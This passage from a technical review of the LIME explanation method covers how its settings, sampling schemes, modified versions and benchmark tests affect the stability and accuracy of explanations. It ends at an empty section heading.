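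The fill colour in image LIME, like the background sample in KernelSHAP, determines what the explanation compares the input with. Changing the fill from average colours to black can change which parts of a photograph seem to matter, just as changing the background reordered the Shapley values for the four-number sum. Users of image LIME still have to choose a fill colour, without data to guide them.

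Jain and colleagues kept explanations from depending on a fill colour for one type of network, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into squares and processes them as a set, so a programmer can leave some squares out instead of painting over them. But this requires changing how the model's code handles its input, which someone who can only query the model can't do.

### Kernel width, stability and local fidelity

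In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) measured how stability and local fidelity change as the kernel widens. Their first black-box model was a curve with a single feature, so each explanation was the slope of a straight line. They measured stability with the CSI, which indicates whether repeated runs give a feature the same weight, and local fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

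As the kernel widened, stability rose and local fidelity fell. Fidelity falls because a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one. Visani and colleagues attribute the rise in stability to the wider spread of the samples, which makes the estimated slope vary less. Their explanation depends on the line's errors being equally large at every width. But the errors shrink as the stretch gets shorter, which makes the slope more stable, so the trade-off may not hold for every model.

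OptiLIME lets the user set a target for R² and then searches for the widest kernel that meets it. Visani and colleagues tried this with a target of 0.9 on a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 features. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old patient, but by only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the younger patient was less stable. It needed a narrower kernel to reach the target, probably because the model was less linear around that patient.

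The user still has to choose a target R², but this is easier to interpret than a kernel width. A lower target would give steadier explanations that describe a larger part of the model. These results come from LIME without bins. With the default bins, the kernel width doesn't affect the limits of the weights for a linear model, so the trade-off may be quite different.

In the same experiments, the default ridge penalty distorted the fit when the kernel was narrow. Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty because it helps with noisy data, whereas LIME fits the model's exact outputs. This reasoning is weaker when LIME bins the features, since two artificial people with the same ones and zeros can then get different outputs.

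### Samplers, bins and packages

In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of generating samples of tabular data. They used the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and a random forest that predicts the species. Each sampler started from the full dataset and generated 150 artificial flowers around the same real one.

Plots of the results show that some samplers had difficulty finding the nearest boundary between species. This matters because if the forest gives every artificial flower the same output, the surrogate's weights are all zero, however important the measurements are to the forest. The comparison covers one flower and gives no scores, so it shows that the choice of sampler can matter but not how often.

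Sokol and colleagues also point out that binning changes what a tabular explanation means, because a weight is a comparison between ranges of values when features are binned and a slope when they aren't. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports a median R² of 0.545 without bins and 0.623 with them, for the same random forest and the same 120 people. The better fit doesn't make the binned version more correct, because the two surrogates describe different things.

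Users may make this choice without knowing it. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the localModel package computes new bins for each input, while the iml package uses no bins. Someone who switches packages can therefore get a different kind of explanation that is also called LIME.

### When rerunning LIME changes more than the setting does

The main experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared the effect of grouping ages with the variation between repeated runs. The random forest predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researcher sorted ages into groups and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their group before giving it to the forest, which stayed the same. For example, with three groups of equal width, the forest received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41.

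The table shows how much the score for age typically changed when the ages were grouped, divided by the typical change from rerunning the explainer on the original ages with a new seed. A value above 1 means that grouping the ages changed the score more than a new seed did.

| How ages were grouped | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 groups of equal width | 3.2 | 59 |
| 5 groups of equal width | 0.6 | 9.1 |
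| 10 groups of equal width | 0.06 | 3.4 |
| 3 groups with equal numbers of people | 1.15 | 17 |
| 5 groups with equal numbers of people | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 10 groups with equal numbers of people | 0.10 | 2.4 |

Grouping may have had an effect even where LIME's values are below 1. The researcher used the same random draws before and after grouping, which makes even small effects visible. But a user who compared two single runs with different seeds couldn't have told those effects from noise.

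The table also does not show that LIME is more reliable than KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's scores must add up to a set total, so any change in that total must change at least one feature's score, while LIME can absorb such a change in the constant term of its formula. LIME also fitted a single slope across all ages here, which tends to smooth out the steps between groups. The top three features typically stayed the same for both methods, so a reader who looked only at those would have seen no change. The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one model.

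### Small changes to the input

People usually expect two nearly identical inputs to have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested this by searching near each input for the neighbour that gave the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the input, x′ is the neighbour, and e(x) and e(x′) are their explanations. The ratio is large when a small change to the input causes a large change in the explanation.

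For random forests trained on standard datasets, they found pairs of almost identical cases that LIME and SHAP explained considerably differently. They also added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations did, and LIME's were among those that changed most. In a simpler test with two features, both LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model and much less stable ones of a neural network.

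Run-to-run variation can also raise this ratio. Suppose two inputs are 0.01 apart and should have the same explanation, but random draws make their explanations differ by 0.02. The ratio is then 2, even though the change to the input had no effect. The search makes this worse because it keeps the largest ratio it finds. Unless the random draws are the same for both inputs, a high ratio doesn't show that LIME is too sensitive to small changes.

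Later work also found LIME less robust than other methods. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes methods that alter the input as less consistent in practice than those that use gradients, even though the two are equivalent on average. If so, the extra inconsistency presumably comes from the limited number of samples. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), LIME appeared to be the least robust of three methods but the most accurate on two measures, so low robustness alone doesn't make an explanation wrong.

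Sometimes a model's behavior changes sharply between two similar inputs. If a bank's model switches rules at age 35, for example, applicants aged 34 and 36 should get different explanations. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) therefore treats robustness to changes in the input separately from robustness to changes in the model or in the explainer's settings. Making the model steadier may not make LIME's explanations much more stable, however. *SAM* (2020) tested image classifiers that resist small changes to pixels and found that their LIME explanations were not consistently more stable than those of ordinary classifiers. One possible reason is that LIME changes whole patches of the image, and those classifiers don't resist changes of that kind.

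Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on what it is used for. Someone debugging a model needs to know about everything that affected its output, including background noise in a photograph. Someone using the model to learn about a disease needs the features that matter consistently across similar patients, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

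### Samples unlike real data

LIME queries the model on altered or invented inputs, many of which look nothing like the model's training data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate, which LIME can produce from a table because it draws each feature independently. Suppose 10% of the people in a table are under 20 and 2% have doctorates, with no overlap. Among 5,000 artificial people, LIME would create about ten who are under 20 and have doctorates. An explanation built on such rows can describe behaviour that the model doesn't show on real inputs.

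Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested for a mismatch between LIME's perturbed samples and the training data, using both text and images. For text, they used 717 online posts about atheism or Christianity from the collection that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. For each post, they ran a statistical test of whether the perturbed samples and an equal number of similar training posts came from the same distribution.

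With 20 or more samples, the test found a difference for every post. The classifier's outputs for the two sets also differed. With 20 samples they differed for 72% of posts, and with 100 samples for nearly all. Five samples were enough to find a difference for all 188 photographs.

These results are less damaging than they sound. LIME's samples are all copies of one post with words missing, so they resemble each other far more than separate posts do. The test would therefore probably find a difference even if every copy read like a genuine post. The test can also detect smaller differences when the sets are larger. Rahnama and Boström found that a greater mismatch went with lower local fidelity only in some cases.

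Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence that unfamiliar samples affect a model. When they blacked out half of each photograph at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The network seemed to respond to the pattern of black squares instead of the visible parts. LIME also hides about half the patches in a typical sample, so its weights may partly reflect this response. Training the network on images with missing squares reduced the problem, which suggests that unfamiliarity was a major cause. But explanations of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

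Rahnama and Boström suggest replacing LIME's random alterations of the input with real training cases that resemble it. Those samples would be realistic, but LIME would then need actual training examples even for text and images.

### Different questions and unwanted variation

LIME explanations made with different settings can differ without either being wrong. Sokol and Flach argue that the interpretable features define the question an explanation answers, and the same is true of the neighbourhood and the reference value. An analyst who wants to know how age affects a model's predictions for a bank's customers in general should use a wider neighbourhood than one who wants to know how it affects predictions for people like the 34-year-old applicant.

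This defence is convincing when someone chose the setting to fit a question, but it is harder to apply to fill colours. Most people want to know how a classifier would respond if parts of the picture were missing, rather than recoloured, and every colour is an imperfect substitute for their absence. Disagreement between colours therefore indicates how much the explanation depends on the substitute.

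Default settings are a less clear-cut case. It is reasonable to explain a prediction without binning feature values, but a user whose package does this by default may believe that the weights compare ranges. Differences between packages are repeatable and have a known cause, but the user did not choose them. Recording the package and its settings at least lets a reader work out what the weights measure.

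The defence doesn't cover random draws, because nobody's question depends on a seed. Knab and colleagues point out that people who receive inconsistent explanations don't know what causes the inconsistency. An analyst can find the cause by running LIME with several seeds and the same settings, then changing one setting and reusing those seeds. If the top patch still depends on the fill colour, the analyst should report the explanation for each colour.

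## Modified versions of LIME, and which of them need more data

Knab and colleagues' survey lists 48 modified versions of LIME, 20 of which aim to make explanations more stable. The survey groups them by the problem they address (locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or efficiency) and by the step of LIME they change. It doesn't group them by whether they need training data, although that can determine whether an outside auditor can use them.

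The names are easy to confuse. GLIME, G-LIME and gLIME are three different methods, and the survey also lists both an S-LIME and an s-LIME.

### Sampling until the order is settled

S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, works out how many samples each explanation needs. Before Lasso adds a feature to the surrogate, S-LIME compares how strongly the best candidate and the runner-up correlate with the still unexplained part of the output, by calculating

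Z = (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂) / √(2s²/n)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two estimated correlations, n is the number of samples, and s² measures how much the difference varies from sample to sample. The 2 is there because the test asks whether a second run, as noisy as the first, would choose the same feature. If Z is above 1.645, the estimated risk of a different choice is below 5% and S-LIME accepts the feature. Otherwise it starts again with n × (1.645/Z)² samples. (The user can set a stricter or looser risk.)

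For the formula x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, Lasso's 20% error rate with 1,000 samples implies a typical Z of about 0.6, so S-LIME would increase the number of samples to roughly 7,500. If two features matter equally, Z stays near zero and the required number becomes very large, so the user also sets a maximum.

With a maximum of 10,000 samples, all 20 runs on the single tumour case gave the same top four features in the same order. The Jaccard index for the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. For the support-vector machine, the index rose from 0.18 to 0.67 with a maximum of 100,000 samples.

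But standard LIME had only 1,000 samples in these comparisons. They show that more samples help, and a user could also get that benefit by running LIME with 10,000 every time. S-LIME adds a way to stop early on easy cases and to detect unresolved ties. It tests only which features come first, not whether their weights are accurate. It needs no more data than standard LIME.

### Drawing samples near the input

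GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, builds the kernel's weights into the sampling instead of discounting distant samples afterwards. It draws nearby samples more often and counts every sample equally. In the variant for images that is closest to LIME, it keeps each patch with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

where σ is the kernel width. With unlimited samples, this gives the same explanation as LIME with the straight-line distance that Tan and colleagues used.

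A second variant adds random noise to the image instead of hiding patches. The table compares both variants with ALIME, which uses a neural network trained on data to weight the samples. The figures are average Jaccard indices for the top 20 patches, with 1,024 samples per run.

| Method | Width 0.25 | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME, hiding patches | 0.998 | 0.772 | 0.725 | 0.661 |
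| GLIME, adding noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| ALIME | 0.803 | 0.688 | 0.660 | 0.640 |

The 0.998 is less impressive than it looks. At a width of 0.25, the formula hides a given patch about once in nine million samples. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, only about one run in 200 would include any altered copy of a 40-patch photograph. The other runs would query the model 1,024 times on the unaltered photograph, so they would agree with each other without showing which patches matter.

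The variant that adds noise doesn't have this problem, and it needs no fill colour. However, its surrogate describes how the model responds to slight noise, whereas hiding a patch tests how the model responds when the content disappears. Tan and colleagues show that when the features are single pixels and there is no ridge penalty, the noise variant becomes SmoothGrad, a method that averages a model's gradients around the input.

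GLIME needs no training data for images or text. In a test on 100 film reviews, the GLIME variant that hides features was more stable than LIME. The researchers expect GLIME to extend to tables. Adding equal noise to table columns such as age and income would make sense only after rescaling them, which requires knowing the spread of each column.

### Choosing samples instead of drawing them

*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) applies experimental design to LIME to save energy, since thousands of queries per explanation use a lot of it when the black-box model is large. Experimental design is the branch of statistics that plans measurements to get the most information from a small number of them. Green LIME searches for the set of samples that leaves the least overall uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients.

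With one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the input. Points farther apart determine the slope more precisely, but the kernel gives less weight to distant points, so the best distance is a compromise. The method then scatters the remaining samples closely around those two points, because querying the model again at the same point would add no information.

The researchers tested this on the one-feature curve from the OptiLIME experiments. They explained 11 inputs 100 times each, with ten samples per explanation. The average error was lower than LIME's at ten of the inputs, by up to 21%. It was 35% higher at the last input, which lies at the edge of the range.

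The other measure is the correlation between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. With only one feature, the size of this correlation is the same for every fitted line, and its sign depends on whether the line slopes up or down. At one input, the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for Green LIME. This implies that LIME got the direction of the effect wrong in about 30% of runs, while Green LIME almost never did.

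This is promising for models that are slow or expensive to query, but a result on one smooth curve is little evidence of how well the method would work on a model with 20 features. The kernel widths also came from OptiLIME's search, which runs LIME many times and would use up much of the saving. Green LIME still takes the average and spread of each column from the training data.

UnRAvEL, the method in *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021), picks samples one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and chooses the next sample where that uncertainty is high but the input is close. Saini and Prasad report better stability than LIME. The only number UnRAvEL takes from the training data is the average of the columns' standard deviations, which it uses to control how far from the input it explores.

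### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME changes the regression instead of the samples. Saini and Prasad describe each weight as a weighted average of a prior value, which represents existing knowledge, and the estimate from LIME's samples.

Suppose an analyst expects income to have a weight of 0.20, and two runs of LIME estimate it at 0.10 and 0.14. If the prior and the samples count equally, BayLIME reports 0.15 and 0.17. This halves the gap between the runs, but it would do so even if the analyst's guess were badly wrong, so better agreement between runs is not evidence that the prior was right. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) names bias from incorrect priors as the method's main limitation. With more samples, the prior usually has less influence, which reduces both the bias and the improvement in agreement between runs.

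An expert can supply a prior without any data, but G-LIME gets its prior from the training data. According to Knab and colleagues, it runs standard LIME on every training row and combines the results.

### More flexible surrogates

Some recent versions replace the linear formula. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples. They then convert the tree into a small neural network with gradual rather than abrupt splits, and adjust the network to match the black-box model more closely.

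They tested this on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network as the black-box model. The table shows the results for four of these datasets. Stability is the average similarity between the explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that the features have the same relative weights in every run.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
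| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the linear formula on seven of the eight datasets but was less stable on all eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the extra variation could help users by raising the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This is hard to accept because a user who runs the method once can't know which explanation they got. But the loss of stability is small on most of the tables, and an R² of 0.297 means the linear formula failed to capture most of the variation in the model's output.

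*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines a non-linear surrogate with samples from a ball around the input, and reports significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and model tested. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) covers SMILE, a version of LIME that replaces cosine distance with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another.

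It is difficult to say which of these versions is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the versions they surveyed. Many papers compare a new version only with standard LIME. Papers that include another modified version in the comparison often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because code for those two is available.

### Real rows instead of artificial people

*DLIME* (2019) removes the random draws. It sorts the training rows into clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. It then finds the rows nearest to the input, takes the cluster that most of them belong to, and fits a linear regression to all the rows in that cluster.

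DLIME gives the same explanation each time it is run with the same table and settings. The rows it uses describe real people, so they avoid implausible combinations such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. However, DLIME needs the rows themselves, whereas standard tabular LIME can work from column statistics alone.

The explanation still depends on which applications the bank happened to collect. A different table would have led to different clusters and a different regression. Rerunning DLIME on the same table can't reveal this variation, but running it on random subsets of the table could.

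Small clusters cause a more serious problem. The tumour data has 30 measurements per row, so a linear formula needs 31 coefficients. A cluster of 300 rows is enough to estimate them, although many of those rows may be far from the input. With 35 rows, the formula can match almost every quirk of the cluster and appear to fit very well. With fewer than 31, many different formulas match the rows exactly, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them. LIME could generate more samples, but DLIME has only the rows in the table. Zhou and colleagues object to the lack of nearby rows, and Saini and Prasad point out that dividing the data unevenly into clusters harms local fidelity.

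Using real rows also restores the correlations that LIME removes by sampling each feature independently. Realistic samples show how the model behaves on the kinds of cases it will be used on, but they make it harder to separate the effects of related features. For example, a tumour's radius, perimeter and area rise together, so it is hard to tell from real tumours which of the three a model relies on.

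*MeLIME* (2020) describes a similar method called K-LIME, which divides the data into K clusters and fits one linear model to each. K is set to make the models fit as well as possible. Everyone in a cluster gets the same coefficients, so the explanations are less specific to each person.

### Autoencoders and generative models

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. ALIME trains one on the training data and uses it to decide which samples are close to the input. A sample z gets the weight

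exp(−‖AE(x) − AE(z)‖₁)

where AE is the autoencoder's output and the double bars add up the absolute differences. Two inputs can therefore count as close even if many of their raw values differ, as long as the autoencoder represents them similarly. Tan and colleagues give two accounts of where ALIME's samples come from: adding noise to the input, and taking the nearest training rows. Only the second would guarantee realistic samples.

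In their experiment at a width of 0.25, ALIME was about twice as stable as LIME. But GLIME with added noise was more stable than ALIME at every width, and it didn't need an autoencoder. The comparison used photographs, while Knab and colleagues classify ALIME as a method for medical tables, so its results on tables could be different. Saini and Prasad's more basic objection is that the autoencoder is another model to explain.

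Other versions learn the distribution of the training data and draw new samples from that distribution. According to Knab and colleagues, GMM-LIME fits a mixture of bell curves, and SEGAL uses a generative model for time series. MeLIME offers several generators, including a variational autoencoder, which turns random codes into new cases.

A mixture fitted to loan applications can preserve the link between age and income, so it would rarely produce a 20-year-old with a senior manager's salary. Unlike DLIME, it can produce as many synthetic applicants as the regression needs. It still draws them at random, so explanations can vary between runs. If the table is small, the mixture may leave out unusual but real kinds of applicants.

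Realistic samples matter most when the model's owner wants to deceive the person explaining it. Stadler and colleagues describe a trick in which an extra classifier checks whether each input looks real. A bank could use it to send real applicants to a biased model and artificial ones to an unbiased model, so LIME would explain a model that the bank doesn't use for its decisions. Stadler and colleagues suggest drawing samples from a distribution as close as possible to that of the real inputs. An auditor who suspected this trick would need representative data, and the bank would be a poor source for it.

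### One per cent of the value

Geada and colleagues wrote a version of LIME for business rules without training data, as part of the TrustyAI toolkit. It draws each number from a normal distribution centred on the input's own value v, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × v.

| Value in the input | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.90 to 5.10 |
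| 50,000 | 500 | 49,020 to 50,980 |

A value of zero never changes, so the samples contain no information about its effect. This is a serious problem in credit applications, where having no missed payments may be the strongest point in someone's favour. The explanation can't show this benefit unless the code treats zero as a special case.

If the value 5 is a count, such as the number of existing loans, it changes too little to matter. If the bank refuses anyone with more than six loans, the decision is the same at 4.9 and 5.1. The same can happen with an income of 50,000. If the bank refuses everyone who earns less than 40,000, the threshold is 20 standard deviations away, and in practice no sample will reach it.

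If no more than a tenth of the samples get a "yes", the toolkit changes more features at once and doubles the number of samples. This is only a partial remedy, because the spread of each number stays at 1% and the samples still don't reach the income threshold.

The standard deviation this rule gives also depends on how the table records a fact. For a 34-year-old applicant, it is about four months if the table lists age, but about 20 years if the table lists the birth year, 1992. LIME would therefore barely vary the age but would vary the birth year by decades, even though both columns contain the same information. Statistics from a training table prevent this, because ages and birth years have the same spread.

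The surrogate's inputs also show only whether a value changed, not whether it rose or fell. For a model with a smooth numerical output, the effects of small rises and falls would largely cancel out. The approach is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, where the aim is to find which changes reverse the outcome.

Despite these problems, TrustyAI's version did at least as well as standard LIME in the benchmarks. Geada and colleagues compared the two on nine combinations of artificial datasets and models, using seven measures of quality. TrustyAI's version scored better in 36 of the 63 comparisons and ran 1.8 to 3.7 times faster. Most of its advantage came from the two measures of closeness to Shapley values, where it scored better in 14 of 18 comparisons. On the other five measures, it scored better in about half (22 of 45).

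They also explained a neural network trained on 10,459 applications for home-equity loans. Removing the features that TrustyAI ranked highest changed the decision or at least halved the score more often than removing standard LIME's top features, whether they removed one feature or ten. TrustyAI's stability index for coefficients (CSI) was 72, compared with 65 for standard LIME with bins and 63 without. The index for the choice of features (VSI) did not differ noticeably.

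These results show that a version without training data can compete with the standard one. It's unclear whether the 1% rule helps, because the toolkit also makes other changes, such as discarding distant samples instead of down-weighting them and reducing the weights of features that don't separate the two outcomes well. A test that changed only the spread would better test the rule.

Giving each feature a plausible range could avoid the problem with zeros without training data, but someone who knows the subject would have to supply the ranges. The same toolkit already accepts such ranges when it searches for changes that would reverse a decision. In one example, the user lets age vary from 18 to 80 and years of employment from 0 to 30.

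### Whether realism has to be bought with data

Judging by DLIME and the generative versions, more realistic samples seem to require more data. S-LIME and GLIME improve stability without additional data. Using training data doesn't guarantee realistic samples, though. Green LIME and UnRAvEL use it only to set the scale of their changes, so they can still combine values that never occur together.

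Some versions also make samples more realistic without the model's training data. SS-LIME, as Knab and colleagues describe it, replaces words with others of similar meaning, so the altered text still reads naturally. This takes knowledge of the language, which can come from a general source. MPS-LIME uses only the image itself to select groups of neighbouring patches, which should leave fewer scattered holes.

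TrustyAI's samples are often realistic as well. An applicant aged 34.2 who earns 41,300 could easily exist, because small changes to a real person usually produce another plausible person. But such samples show only the effects of small changes. To learn how the model would treat the same applicant at 50, someone has to know what incomes and debts 50-year-olds tend to have. A model trained on public data may supply this kind of knowledge for text and photographs, but for a bank's customers it usually has to come from the bank's records or from someone who knows the customers well.

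## Tests against known answers and with people

Stability can't show that an explanation is correct, because a program that gave every loan applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable without querying the model.

But an unstable ranking can fairly reflect features that are almost equally important. Conti and colleagues created artificial tables in which they set each feature's true importance, trained random forests on them, and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases. LIME's rankings were less stable when the true importances were closer together.

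To test whether an explanation is correct, researchers need a case where they already know the answer.

### Classifiers that use ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME against known answers in 2016, using reviews of books and DVDs. They trained decision trees and sparse linear classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review. Because they could read those words directly from the classifier, they could count how many appeared in LIME's ten-word explanation. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them for both kinds of classifier and both kinds of review.

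This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words. However, a word counted as found even if its weight was far too large or had the wrong sign. The researchers also used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the library's default. Because reviews are text, LIME needed no data table, so the result isn't evidence about column statistics or bins.

A second test simulated users who distrust certain words. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting those words from the review changed it. The simulated user had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy from the explanation alone. LIME's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was between 92% and 97%, compared with 82% to 94% for a gradient-based method. But the correct answers came from deleting words, which is also how LIME makes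 its samples, so the test suited LIME better than the gradient-based method.

### Neural networks with known behaviour

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and compared each method's scores with those the behaviour implies. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

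| Behaviour of the network | LIME | LIME with Lasso | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.092 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| All conditions must hold | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Any one condition is enough | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

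LIME had smaller errors than KernelSHAP on the four harder behaviours, but Shapley sampling, which estimates the same values as KernelSHAP, did better than LIME on all four. KernelSHAP's errors therefore probably come from using too few samples, not from Shapley values themselves.

The researchers also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word, so the right explanation of that response is the trigger word. In the more reliable of two versions, deleting one word at a time put 100% of the score on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37% and KernelSHAP 14%. Deleting single words is ideal when one word determines the response, but it would fail if a prompt contained two triggers, because deleting either one would leave the response unchanged.

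### When the correct answer depends on a removal rule

Lee and colleagues calculated most of their correct scores for tables by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) define the true importance of a part of the input as how much the model's output falls when only that part is removed.

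In the "Free prize" email, deleting "Free" lowers the spam score from 0.90 to 0.30, and deleting "prize" lowers it to 0.40, so by this definition the true scores are 0.60 and 0.50. LIME gave 0.50 and 0.40, and the Shapley values were 0.45 and 0.35. Both methods calculated correctly, but their scores differ from the true scores because they also include each word's effect when the other is absent, which the definition leaves out.

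For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of artificial birds and removed a wing or beak by replacing it with background. LIME and KernelSHAP hid patches in the same way, so the explanations and the correct answers were based on the same removal rule. The framework also trains models on birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble the training data. But LIME had 1,500 samples per explanation and KernelSHAP had 25, so a poor result for KernelSHAP would be weak evidence against Shapley values.

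For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance as the change in the output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range, which is close to a slope. Default tabular LIME compares one quarter of the data with the rest, so its weights could be correct as comparisons and still score badly. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested, but some of the errors may come from this kind of mismatch.

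### LIME and SHAP on the same tables

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared LIME and SHAP on three kinds of artificial table with 20 features. Only the first five or six features helped determine which of three classes a row belonged to. LIME used 1,000 samples, and SHAP's DeepExplainer used 200 background rows. The results are averages over four repetitions, each with a new table and neural network.

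| How the features determine the class | Rank correlation with the true scores: LIME | SHAP | Share of the true top features found: LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.915 | 0.801 |
| Curves and a product | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.423 | 0.515 |
| Mostly products of two features | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.367 | 0.478 |

LIME's 0.696 is better than it looks, because 15 of the 20 features have a true score of zero. A method that ranked the other five perfectly would still get only 0.76 unless it gave all 15 the same score. The 0.367 in the last row is not far above the 0.30 that picking six features at random would give on average.

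LIME handles products of features poorly because it averages each feature's effect over the values of the others. Suppose a model multiplies two features that each average zero. Increasing the first raises the output when the second is positive and lowers it when the second is negative. These effects nearly cancel across LIME's samples, so both features get weights near zero. For an input of 1.5 and 1, the Shapley values would be 0.75 each, half of the product.

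The true scores come from the formula that generated the data, but the network may not have learned that formula. On the two harder kinds of table, it classified every training row correctly but only about 85% of new rows. It had evidently memorized some noise, so it may use features that the formula ignores, and an accurate explanation would score lower for reporting them. The true scores also multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its average. Using the average as a reference value is closer to SHAP's comparison than to LIME's.

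On real data, LIME and SHAP scored almost the same. Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. On a scale where lower is better, LIME scored 0.395 and SHAP 0.397 for income data, and 0.374 and 0.376 for credit-card defaults. These scores evaluate a ranking averaged over many people, so they can't show whether either method explained one person's prediction correctly.

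The quality of an explanation may depend more on the data than on the choice of method. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and a simpler removal method on 32 datasets. They concluded that the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to affect quality most.

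### Explaining the model and learning about the world

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead anyone who reads it as a list of real-world causes. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes an artificial dataset in which three features determine the class and seven others are redundant. When the data had little noise, LIME's top three features matched the random forest's own ranking much better than they matched the three real causes. The forest relied more on the redundant features, and LIME's explanations correctly reflected this.

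Wang and colleagues tested how often that reading fails. In the 2024 version of their study, they simulated 100 tables under favourable conditions, with independent features, no noise in the outcomes, and a linear formula separating the two classes. The models were 82% to 99% accurate on new rows. With its bins switched off, LIME often gave the right sign when there were few features. With more than 20, it did no better than chance, giving the right sign only about half the time.

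SHAP did even worse, partly because its scores aren't meant to match the sign of a coefficient. They reflect how a person's value differs from the average. In a separate simulation of loan applicants, dividing each score by that difference raised the rank correlation with the true coefficients from near zero to about 0.6.

A revised version from 2026 is more favourable to LIME. It uses 81 tables with 5,000 rows and 10, 20 or 30 features, and varies the correlation between features and the number of curved terms and interactions. LIME's average score for direction was at least 0.9 in all but the most extreme version of the test, although some tables scored much lower. The better average may be due to the new tables, since some of the earlier ones had up to 100 features or as few as 100 rows. The new scoring is also more lenient where the true effect is tiny.

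Explanations matched the world less well when the model was less accurate, when there were more features, and when features were correlated. LIME doesn't always cause the mismatch. At the strongest correlation setting in the revised study, one feature is an exact copy of another, so no model could learn from the data which of the two matters.

The revised study's test of LIME's rankings has a different weakness. The researchers get the "true" ranking by running LIME on the formula that generated the data, then compare it with LIME's ranking for the trained model. If LIME distorts both rankings in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the distortion. The test therefore measures how closely the model resembles the formula much more than it measures whether LIME ranks features correctly.

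Averaging LIME over several seeds improved the rankings but did not prevent the failures. Training ten accurate models on each table and comparing their LIME rankings gave a better warning sign. The more the rankings agreed, the closer they tended to be to the "true" ranking, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was only 0.22 for the direction of effects. Some of the 0.70 correlation is expected, because both quantities measure how much LIME's ranking changes from one fitted function to another. Still, a bank whose equally accurate models have different LIME rankings shouldn't use any one ranking to decide what makes customers default.

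### Scores without a known answer

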